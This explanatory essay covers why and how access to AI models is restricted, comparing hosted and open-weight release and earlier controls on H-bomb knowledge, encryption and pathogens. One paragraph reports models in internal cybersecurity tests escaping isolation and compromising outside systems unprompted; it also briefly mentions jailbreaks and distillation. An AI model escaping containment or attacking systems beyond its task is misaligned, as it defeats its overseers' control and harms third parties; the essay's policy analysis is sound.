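# Why access to AI models is restricted and how the restrictions have expanded

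## What is restricted, and for what reasons

An access restriction limits who may use an AI model, which of its abilities they may use, or what it may output. Since June 2026 the US company Anthropic has sold one model in two forms, Claude Fable for the public and Claude Mythos for users it has vetted. The two differ only in their safeguards, the systems that intercept risky requests. At launch, members of the public who asked Fable for help with hacking got answers from a weaker model, while vetted security teams using Mythos got answers from the full model.

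Companies set most limits on access themselves, and governments impose others. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks an access decision into three parts: which component of a model people can reach, what they may do with it, and which group gets that permission. Public argument often reduces this to a choice between "open" and "closed" models, which can't describe a case like Fable and Mythos, where one company gives two groups different permissions over the same thing.

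### Where a limit can sit

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. If the developer publishes that file for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. People often call such models open source, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of their developers do not release the training data and training code. With the weights alone, a user can still run the model privately, study its internal workings, retrain it or pass it on.

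Hosted use keeps the model file on the company's servers. Users send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and gave a rationale for it. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool, and a company can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model that approved users could reach only through a website and an API.

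A company that hosts its model can also restrict a single feature. Google's image-analysis service, another of Shevlane's examples, recognises only the faces of certain celebrities, and only for customers Google approves. The company can also restrict a single topic, usually with a classifier, a smaller automated system that screens requests or outputs and can block them. Fable's classifiers at launch covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. Anthropic kept the pairing of Fable and Mythos in its November 2026 upgrade. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes one underlying model, with safeguards that allow Fable to be released to everyone.

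A company can loosen or tighten the restrictions on a model it hosts, but it loses most of that control once it publishes the weights. A host can update filters, cut off a user, watch for misuse or shut the whole system down, powers that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) contrasts with the developer's position after publishing weights. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot reverse that decision, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes. Sites that store models for download can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved the file still has it. A gradual release can also fail if the weights leak early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights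 leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

Safeguards in a published model are also fragile, because users can retrain the model until it stops refusing. It is harder to give the model an ability it never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful examples from the training data was ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

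Hosted access is not fully reversible either. Solaiman recounts that outsiders used OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models. A rival can also train its own model on a hosted model's outputs, a practice called distillation, and it keeps that model even if the provider later closes the rival's account.

The largest open-weight models are free to download, but running and retraining them takes expensive computers and expertise. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that an easy interface can let malicious people with few computer skills use a model, whether it is open or closed.

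### Dangerous abilities and objectionable messages

A capability control is a restriction meant to stop a model from helping someone do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer or making a pathogen. OpenAI applied one to its model Astra in September 2026. *Path to Astra* rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a model with that rating. Anthropic also applied a capability control to Fable at launch, diverting most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model.

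A speech rule restricts what a model's output says or depicts because someone judges the message or image itself harmful, unlawful or unsuitable. In 2019, Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often "unethical, biased or offensive". Shevlane considers this a poor solution, since users either could not run the chatbot at all or could find substitute code online and get the full chatbot, including its offensive replies. Filters on sexual images are another example. Solaiman points out that these filters may be unable to tell sexual content from other nudity, or consensual from non-consensual material, and that cultures disagree about what they should block.

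Political persuasion could fall under either heading, and OpenAI has treated it both ways. Its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to a model's tested abilities, originally tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped it. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, and by limiting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying. Fortune (2025) described the change as a move to terms of service and monitoring after release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted some of the other revisions but not this one, and considered the tracking of persuasion one of the original's best features.

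What a company has to find out depends on whether it restricts a capability or bans a use. Suppose a political campaign asks a model for ten thousand messages, each tailored to one voter. Under a capability control, the company would test whether the messages shift opinion much more than messages the campaign's own staff could write. A ban on campaign use would not require this test, because it applies even if the messages persuade nobody.

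### The reasons for restriction, and what each assumes

Companies and governments give eight main reasons for limiting access. Each depends on a factual claim, and evidence against one claim may not weaken the others.

The main reason Anthropic gives for Fable's safeguards is preventing misuse. This reason holds if the model provides uplift, meaning that it improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, and if that person could not get the same help elsewhere, such as from a search engine. (Writers on open weights call the danger a model adds beyond existing tools its marginal risk.) The safeguards must also withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past them. Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that the same help can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Someone repairing a software flaw and someone about to exploit it may ask the same question. Blocking the topic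 stops both people, while vetting is an attempt to tell them apart.

A second reason is to give defenders time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which people who protect computer systems can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. This reasoning assumes that the ability will spread anyway and that defenders will use the time well. It justifies only a delay, which may be short. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Finding a flaw also achieves little until someone repairs it, and OpenAI lists underfunded maintenance among the problems that have persisted for decades. The argument may suit software better than biology, where one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests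 that attackers currently have the advantage.

Denying a model to rivals or hostile states makes sense only if they cannot soon build or obtain something comparable. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to train competing models in authoritarian countries by distilling its Claude models, and it warns that the copies could lack appropriate safeguards. The lead to protect is not large, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 when it published the weights of R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. A small gap makes denial look futile, but if copying helped to narrow it, the case for guarding outputs is stronger.

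A company may restrict access to a model that poses no danger in order to protect commercial secrets. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the company may believe that publication would let competitors copy the work it paid for. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a restriction is motivated by safety or commerce. Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API partly for commercial reasons, as well as out of worry about mass-produced disinformation. Solaiman found that the more powerful language models of 2018 to 2022, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed, a pattern that either motive would produce.

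Restricting access to protect children assumes that some material or kinds of conversation harm minors more than adults, and that a company can tell who is a minor. Checking age also burdens adults, because it usually means asking them for information too. OpenAI's news page *Safety*, for example, lists new protections for teenagers dated 30 October 2026.

A company that restricts a model to comply with the law may privately think the law is mistaken. It only has to show that the law applies and requires the restriction, while the government has to judge whether the danger is real. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that in 2026 the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls and gave its approval.

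Companies less often say that they restrict models to avoid offence or reputational damage. OpenAI comes close in its Model Spec, which lists maintaining the company's "license to operate" as an aim. The phrase presumably covers regulators as well as public opinion. The assumption is that people will hold the company responsible for its model's output, and that the resulting damage, which can occur even if no user is harmed, would outweigh the value of the requests it refuses.

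The last reason is distrust of the model's own behaviour. During cybersecurity tests inside OpenAI in 2026, models running with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation controls. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to attack it. By August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Distrust supports restricting access only if limiting users makes such behaviour less likely or less damaging. The breach is weak evidence that it does, because it happened inside OpenAI and limits on customers would not have prevented it. Tse and colleagues omit loss of control from their list of open-weight risks because they see no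 substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

One restriction can serve several of these purposes. Fable's block on distillation protects Anthropic's investment and also keeps copies without safeguards from spreading. If the safety argument failed, Anthropic would still have a commercial reason to keep the block.

### The case for open access

The arguments for openness apply to harmless models as much as to dangerous ones, so they are a measure of what any restriction costs.

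Research is the most concrete reason to publish a model's weights. Some work on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, needs direct access to the weights, which an ordinary API does not provide. Published models also let people who could never afford to train one build on existing work. Shevlane offers a partial substitute, in which a company runs researchers' tests on its private model and returns the results, but the researchers then depend on the company's consent.

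Outside scrutiny of a model can also depend on the developer's consent. People who have the weights can check the developer's claims against the model's behaviour and attack the model as a real adversary would, but they may not be free to do so even when the weights are published. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), some major open-weight developers still use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety testing.

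Defence is also an argument for releasing open-weight models. A hospital or a utility can run such a model on its own machines, adapt it to its own systems and keep sensitive data on the premises. It does not have to wait for a supplier's approval or worry that the supplier will withdraw the service during an attack. Attackers gain the same independence, so whether release is worthwhile depends largely on whether defenders outside the vetted group are numerous and capable enough.

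The argument from competition is that a few companies should not control a technology that many others will rely on. Access lowers the cost of entry for smaller firms and spreads influence over how the technology develops. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) endorses part of this argument, saying that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but it also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Shevlane argues, however, that structured access need not centralise power in companies, because they could hand decisions about access to other bodies, or governments could regulate the companies.

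Concerns about free expression apply most directly to rules on what a model may say. Judgements about acceptable content vary with religion, culture and personal belief, and Solaiman observes that the large developers are concentrated in Western countries while people use their systems everywhere. The owner of a hosted model applies its own judgement to every user. Someone who runs a model at home can ask about any lawful subject, and can change the model if it refuses.

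Restrictions also affect fairness between countries. Open weights let people adapt a model to languages that a large company has little commercial reason to serve. Vetting requires someone to decide who deserves trust. When OpenAI limited its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind to selected users, Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) raised the questions of who defines a "legitimate" user and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions. Countries outside the West also share the risks of open weights, because a model published in one country can cause harm in any other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats misuse of open weights as a shared international concern.

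Supporters of restriction can accept most of these benefits and still question how many of them require downloading the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues recommend against unrestricted release of the most capable models and argue that staged release and gated access would preserve many of the aims of open source. That seems right for many commercial applications and some research, but it is much less convincing for users who object to the company's power to refuse them.

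## Before AI: controls on weapons knowledge, cryptography and pathogens, and why controls grow or shrink

Governments restricted dangerous technical knowledge long before AI companies did, with mixed success. The US government failed to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, and in 2000 it gave up most of its controls on encryption software. Its rules on dangerous pathogens expanded sharply after 2001 and remain in force.

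### The hydrogen-bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing American monthly, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no security clearance, had worked out the design over six months from public sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews with government employees. He hoped that explaining it would improve public debate. But the Atomic Energy Act treats all data on the design of nuclear weapons as restricted unless the government has released it, even when a private citizen works it out alone. The government sued to stop the magazine from publishing the technical passages.

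In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. He accepted that nobody could use Morland's article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because the work takes heavy industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. Today this would be called a finding about marginal risk. Some of Morland's facts were already public, but Warren found that no one had published a correct account of the American design.

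Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would do damage to press freedom that a later court could repair, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. He called this the "disparity of risk". The argument is flawed because it can justify suppressing almost anything if the imagined disaster is large enough. Warren never estimated how likely the article was to lead to a bomb, and he conceded that intelligent, patriotic experts disagreed about the danger.

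The secret came out before the end of the year. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on bomb design on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said someone had declassified them by mistake, and in June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused to lift the injunction. The lawsuit also revealed information. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was broadly right. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but a student newspaper printed it anyway.

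In September the *Madison Press Connection* published another letter about the bomb, by a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government then dropped the case during the appeal, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November, as MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* recounts. No higher court therefore decided whether Warren had been right. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reports that officials suspected laboratory scientists had helped the writers and asked the Justice Department to consider prosecutions. The department announced a year later that it would not prosecute.

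### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the US government classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that if strong encryption spread abroad, foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers could hide their communications from American intelligence.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. He submitted his work to the State Department in June 1992, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department told him that under these rules he needed a licence for the program, for a paper explaining the mathematics, and for a set of plain-English instructions. It dropped the claim about the paper three years later, after he had sued. Snuffle was partly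 a protest. The rules did not cover hash functions, which turn any input into a short string of fixed length, and Bernstein wanted to show how easily someone could turn one into an encryption system.

President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, but the new rules had similar problems. Posting an encryption program online where a foreigner could download it counted as an export. An author could send a printed book of code abroad without a licence but needed one to send the same code on a floppy disk. Officials judged each application on whether it fitted national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but there was no deadline if they referred the case to the President. No court could review a refusal.

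Bernstein won before a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), but that September the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. Earlier the same month, the White House had announced that it would relax the export rules. The January 2000 regulations let companies export most encryption products of any strength after a one-time technical review. Programmers could post freely available source code online if they notified the government. Exports to embargoed countries remained prohibited.

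The lawsuit probably helped, but it was one of several pressures. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so foreign buyers could often get encryption elsewhere if an American company had to turn them away. American software firms were losing sales, online shopping needed secure payments, and more than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls.

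### Is code expression or a working device?

The *Bernstein* panel had to decide whether requiring a licence for source code restricted speech. Source code is the text that programmers write and other software translates into instructions a machine can run. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or blueprint because it can control a computer without the user learning anything from it.

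The panel answered that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It also thought the government's argument went too far, because computers would soon obey spoken commands and the same reasoning would then let officials license speech. Judge Nelson dissented. He thought exporting encryption code was more like exporting a device, because most people who obtain it want to hide their messages and have no interest in discussing the code.

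Two years later, another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, reached a different result in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued under a 1998 law against distributing such tools. The court agreed that code can be speech, just as a recipe is speech even though the cook needs an oven. But someone has to read a recipe, decide to follow it and cook before it has any effect, whereas a program can do its work after a single click. The court therefore treated code as both expression and device, and held that the law was aimed only at the device. It compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan printed on it, which a government could ban for opening jail cells without censoring the slogan.

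This reasoning made the ban on DeCSS easier to defend. A rule aimed at a message must normally serve a compelling public interest by the least restrictive means. The ban only had to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening much more speech than necessary. The court found that the ban met this standard and ruled against Corley.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The *Bernstein* panel objected mainly to the licensing system, in which officials could refuse permission indefinitely with no clear criteria, and it left open which test a better-designed rule would have to meet. In *Corley*, Congress had defined the banned tools in advance, and the studios had to prove their case to a judge. A government could lose the first kind of case and win the second even if every judge agreed that code is partly speech. (How courts treat the output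 of AI models is a further dispute.)

### Pathogens in the laboratory

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection. Almost nothing in US law stopped private citizens from owning them. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and to register laboratories that shipped or received them. Laboratories that already had select agents and did not transfer them did not have to register.

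In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, and five people died. Within weeks Congress banned several groups from possessing select agents, including people with serious criminal records and most nationals of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism. A second law in June 2002 required every laboratory holding a listed agent to register and everyone with access to pass an FBI check. It also created a list of animal and plant diseases under the Department of Agriculture.

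In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person a vetting system lets through. The government responded with more controls on insiders. Regulations in 2012 created a top tier of biological agents and required laboratories to keep assessing the reliability of staff who handled them. The same regulations dropped some less dangerous agents from the list, one of the few times these rules have shrunk.

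Dias and colleagues estimated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010 that each published paper on anthrax or Ebola cost roughly two to five times as much research funding after the new laws as before. Some of the increase may reflect a surge of funding for new laboratories that had not yet produced much, so the effect of the rules alone is hard to estimate.

### The bird-flu papers

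In 1979 the Federation of American Scientists warned Judge Warren that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish. A dispute of that kind arose in 2011 over H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. They wanted to know which mutations health authorities should watch for in wild viruses.

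In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board had no power to compel them, but the journals held the papers back. The board proposed giving the full versions to researchers and health officials with a legitimate need, much as AI companies now give vetted users abilities that they withhold from the public. No one set up such a system in time, partly because of export-control and freedom-of-information laws.

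The board reversed itself in March 2012 after the scientists revised their papers and supplied more information about the risks. It backed publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad, which he did under protest.

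The attempt to control publication delayed the papers by about half a year, but the dispute led to longer restrictions on the research itself. Flu scientists paused this kind of experiment for a year, and the US government began reviewing federally funded work on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. From 2014 to 2017, it also withheld new funding for experiments that might make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous.

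### Why controls grow

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh sets out several ways one restriction can lead to another. He uses "slippery slope" for any case in which a decision you like makes it more likely that other people will later make a decision you oppose. This can happen even when you can draw a logical line between the two decisions, because other people may not draw it in the same place.

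A first step can make the next one cheaper. Volokh imagines a town voting on street cameras, where 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. In each of the last two groups, 30% think any system costs too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets only 42% of the vote and fails, but plain cameras get 56% and pass. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the outcome they liked least, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. Similarly, an AI company that has built a classifier to block questions about pathogens has already paid for much of the system it would need to block another subject.

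An existing rule can also change attitudes, because people tend to assume that a law exists for a good reason. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* explains how that assumption can make them accept other proposals with the same justification. In its example, both sides of a 2001 debate over internet surveillance argued about whether tracking people's web use resembled recording the phone numbers they dialled, which the Supreme Court had allowed in 1979. Few people asked whether recording phone numbers was right to begin with.

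Demands for equal treatment can also extend or loosen a restriction. Some voters may dislike a restriction but dislike an unfair one even more, so once it covers one group they vote to extend it to everyone. The encryption controls were loosened instead. They restricted code on a floppy disk but not on a printed page. The government could have removed the difference by restricting print, and it reserved the right to restrict printed code that a computer could easily scan, but in 2000 it freed most of the code on disks.

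Volokh's cost argument fits the pathogen rules fairly well. By 2001 the CDC already had a list of agents and a registration system, so Congress could extend the rules from shipping to possession without setting up much that was new. But the lower cost does not explain why Congress acted that autumn, after leaving the rules unchanged for five years.

The economist Robert Higgs offers a better explanation of the timing. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which examines the growth of the US government through two world wars and the Depression, he describes a ratchet. The government takes on new powers in an emergency, when the public wants action and tolerates burdens it would normally resist. It gives up only some of those powers afterward, because the agencies and their supporters remain and people have come to see the larger government as normal. The government is therefore larger at the start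 of the next crisis than it was before the last one.

The select-agent rules follow this pattern closely, including the partial retreat in 2012, but encryption controls do not. Days after the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for guaranteed government access to encrypted messages. He dropped the proposal within weeks, even though the timing was very favorable. By then banks, shops and software companies depended on strong encryption, and an emergency was not enough to bring the old controls back.

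Higgs and Volokh write mainly about government decisions. *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*, by the law professor Danielle Citron (2018), describes how restrictions can grow inside companies under government pressure. In 2008, YouTube resisted a US senator's demand that it remove hundreds of Al-Qaeda training videos. Within a decade, the largest platforms had promised the European Commission that they would respond to reports of hate speech within 24 hours. They also planned a shared database of digital fingerprints so that once one company had banned an extremist image, the others could find and review it.

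*What to Do about the Emerging Threat of Censorship Creep* (Citron, 2017) warns that online censorship can expand beyond its original target. This "censorship creep" begins when a government asks companies to act against something widely hated but loosely defined, such as extremism. The companies agree in order to avoid legislation, and build fast, automated systems to keep their promise. Officials can then press them to use the same systems against material that is merely unwelcome. Because the companies run one service for the whole world, a promise made in Brussels can affect what an American may post, even though US law protects more speech. The paper explains how lawful speech could disappear, but it does not measure how much did.

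Loose definitions also caused trouble in the hydrogen-bomb case. While Morland was researching his article, a congressman sent the Department of Energy questions on his behalf about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions.

The last reason controls grow is that officials and companies are blamed more for allowing something harmful than for blocking something useful. If an official approves an experiment and someone uses the result in an attack, the approval can be traced to that official, but if a refusal delays a vaccine by three years, probably no one will connect the two. This problem is separate from Warren's disparity of risk, which compares the size of two harms. Because only the attack has visible victims, unequal blame encourages excessive caution even when the two harms are equally large.

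The harm a control causes can stay hidden for years, as it did with the encryption rules. Companies built deliberately weak encryption into their products to satisfy the export controls of the 1990s. In 2015 security researchers found that many websites still accepted it, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

### What pushes back

If unequal blame were the only influence, restrictions would keep growing, so something else must explain why the encryption controls shrank. Those controls hurt large companies that could calculate their lost sales. A biologist who switches to a less regulated microbe has no comparable figure. Competition works against a restriction mainly when the losers know what they have lost and can organise.

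Foreign supply greatly weakened American controls on encryption. It also weakened American control over the bird-flu papers, because one of the two research teams was Dutch. It mattered less for the hydrogen bomb, because only five countries had one in 1979 and none of them was offering the design for publication. That control still failed, because amateurs in the United States could work out enough of the secret themselves.

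Lawsuits against these controls have been less successful than their fame suggests. *The Progressive* lost in court and could publish only because someone else did so first. Bernstein won, but the court withdrew the opinion before it could settle the law. Still, both lawsuits forced the government to explain its reasons in public, which gave critics specific arguments to attack. Volokh adds that a firm legal right can make modest restrictions easier to pass, because people who fear stricter ones can trust the courts to block them.

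Complaints from users alone seldom ended a control. Scientists' objections probably helped shorten the list of select agents, but the main requirements stayed. Programmers' complaints achieved more once software companies and members of Congress took them up.

Controls on physical samples lasted best. A laboratory can lock a freezer and record who opens it, but a government cannot take back a letter that a newspaper has printed. A company that hosts an AI model can similarly control and record access to it, but published weights cannot be taken back. The comparison has limits, because rivals can train a similar model, whereas nobody can learn to make plague from a sample locked in a freezer.

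The historical record is also biased toward secrets that got out, because successful suppression attracts much less attention. In 1950 *Scientific American* agreed to cut an article on the hydrogen bomb at the government's request and burned 3,000 printed copies. There was no lawsuit, and few people other than historians of nuclear weapons have heard of the incident.

### A measure of expansion

Restrictions can expand in several ways, which do not always occur together. The 2002 pathogen law, for example, let most American scientists keep working with anthrax but required them to provide far more information. The measure below divides expansion into six parts and applies each to the select-agent rules.

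| Part | What counts as expansion | Select-agent rules, 1997 to 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People excluded | More people, professions or countries lose access | New bans on several groups, including people with serious criminal records |
| Topics covered | The restriction reaches more subjects or kinds of request | Animal and plant diseases added; some agents dropped in 2012 |
| Models covered | More models fall under the restriction | No direct equivalent; the rules spread from laboratories that shipped or received agents to all that held them |
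| Data demanded of users | Users must reveal more about themselves or their work | FBI checks for everyone with access, and continuing assessment of staff who handle the most dangerous agents |
| Who decides | The decision moves to someone whom users find harder to question or appeal to | The Department of Agriculture and the FBI joined the CDC |
| Whether users are told | More limits take effect without notice or explanation | Little change; the government publishes the list |

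The six parts cannot be combined into a single score, because there is no obvious way to weigh excluding a country against asking everyone else for a passport. A change can also widen one part while narrowing another. For example, when a company opens a restricted model to anyone who proves their identity, it excludes fewer people but demands more data from those it lets in.

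## 2019 to 2024: from staged release to open weights

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version for nine months. It kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers, where it could supervise users indefinitely. Then Meta and others began publishing the weights of strong models. Nobody could supervise how people used these models, and debate shifted to how much danger each new release added.

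### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs in the same style. On subjects that appeared often in that text, such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable. It also sometimes wrote things that were physically impossible, such as fires burning under water.

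OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was not releasing the full GPT-2 model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI described its concern as "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", which covers both a dangerous ability (mass deception) and objectionable messages. It released a version about a twelfth of the full size and withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.

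OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai replied the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He thought the case for release had received too little careful attention, though he did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

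In May OpenAI turned the delay into a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time so that people could study the effects of each. The February version had 124 million parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. Selected researchers got the largest versions early to test them.

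Two of those researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, compared GPT-2's articles with real ones from the *New York Times*. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version, released in May, 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But the gain was small partly because it was measured against a version OpenAI had already published. The full model's gain over the May version was 0.84 points, more than four times as large.

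Other partners at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to produce white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist propaganda. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but not whether using it would be much better for them than writing propaganda themselves.

OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system might need 99.9% or better. On a website with 100 machine-written articles and 9,900 human-written ones, a detector that is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds would flag 95 of the machine-written articles and 495 of the human-written ones. More than four in five flagged articles would be human-written.

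By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Later that month two master's students at Brown University, with no previous experience of language models, published their own version of the full-sized model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce, which it was not, and that large language models were also the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

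When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone unnoticed, which OpenAI conceded was possible. The Brown copy makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, since anyone had been able to download a model of that size for over two months.

The cost of training such a model then fell from about $43,000 for the original run to about $73 for a slightly better model by January 2026, according to a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy quoted in Willison (2026). Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and was by then at Anthropic, looked back on it in a 2024 essay excerpted in Willison (2024). He thought that people who correctly foresee a risk will still probably misjudge when it arrives. He had also come to distrust proposals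 to license AI developers or make large open models harder to release, because he thought governments rarely give such powers back. Higgs had made much the same argument about the powers governments gain during wars and depressions.

### GPT-3 and continuing supervision

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users in June 2020 without publishing any version of its weights. Applicants joined a waiting list and explained what they wanted to build. Developers needed OpenAI's approval before releasing an application to the public. The company could monitor requests, and it said it would cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or deception. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021 but kept its usage rules.

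The delay in releasing GPT-2 placed no requirements on ordinary users and ended when OpenAI published the weights. GPT-3's users had to tell OpenAI who they were and what they planned to do, and OpenAI could withdraw their access at any time. Jason Rohrer, a game designer, used GPT-3 to run a service that let people talk to simulated characters, including one that a man had modelled on his dead fiancée. In 2021 OpenAI withdrew Rohrer's access after he refused to filter and monitor the conversations.

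Toby Shevlane argued in 2022 that hosting of this kind was the right way to release risky models. A government can publish one fact and keep another secret, but software is harder to divide because it is "how to" information with many possible applications. Shevlane saw no "sweet spot" between users knowing too little to use the software at all and knowing enough to do harm with it. Hosting avoids this problem because the developer can screen each request without handing over the model, much as a laboratory that prints DNA to order can screen requests without selling its machine.

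Under Shevlane's scheme, the developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. To prevent its use for medical diagnosis, for instance, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who wanted a diagnosis tool. Use controls are of little use without modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from retraining the model or building a copy without the limits. Shevlane thought that hosting the model as a service gave the developer far more control than trying to lock a model that runs on the user's own computer.

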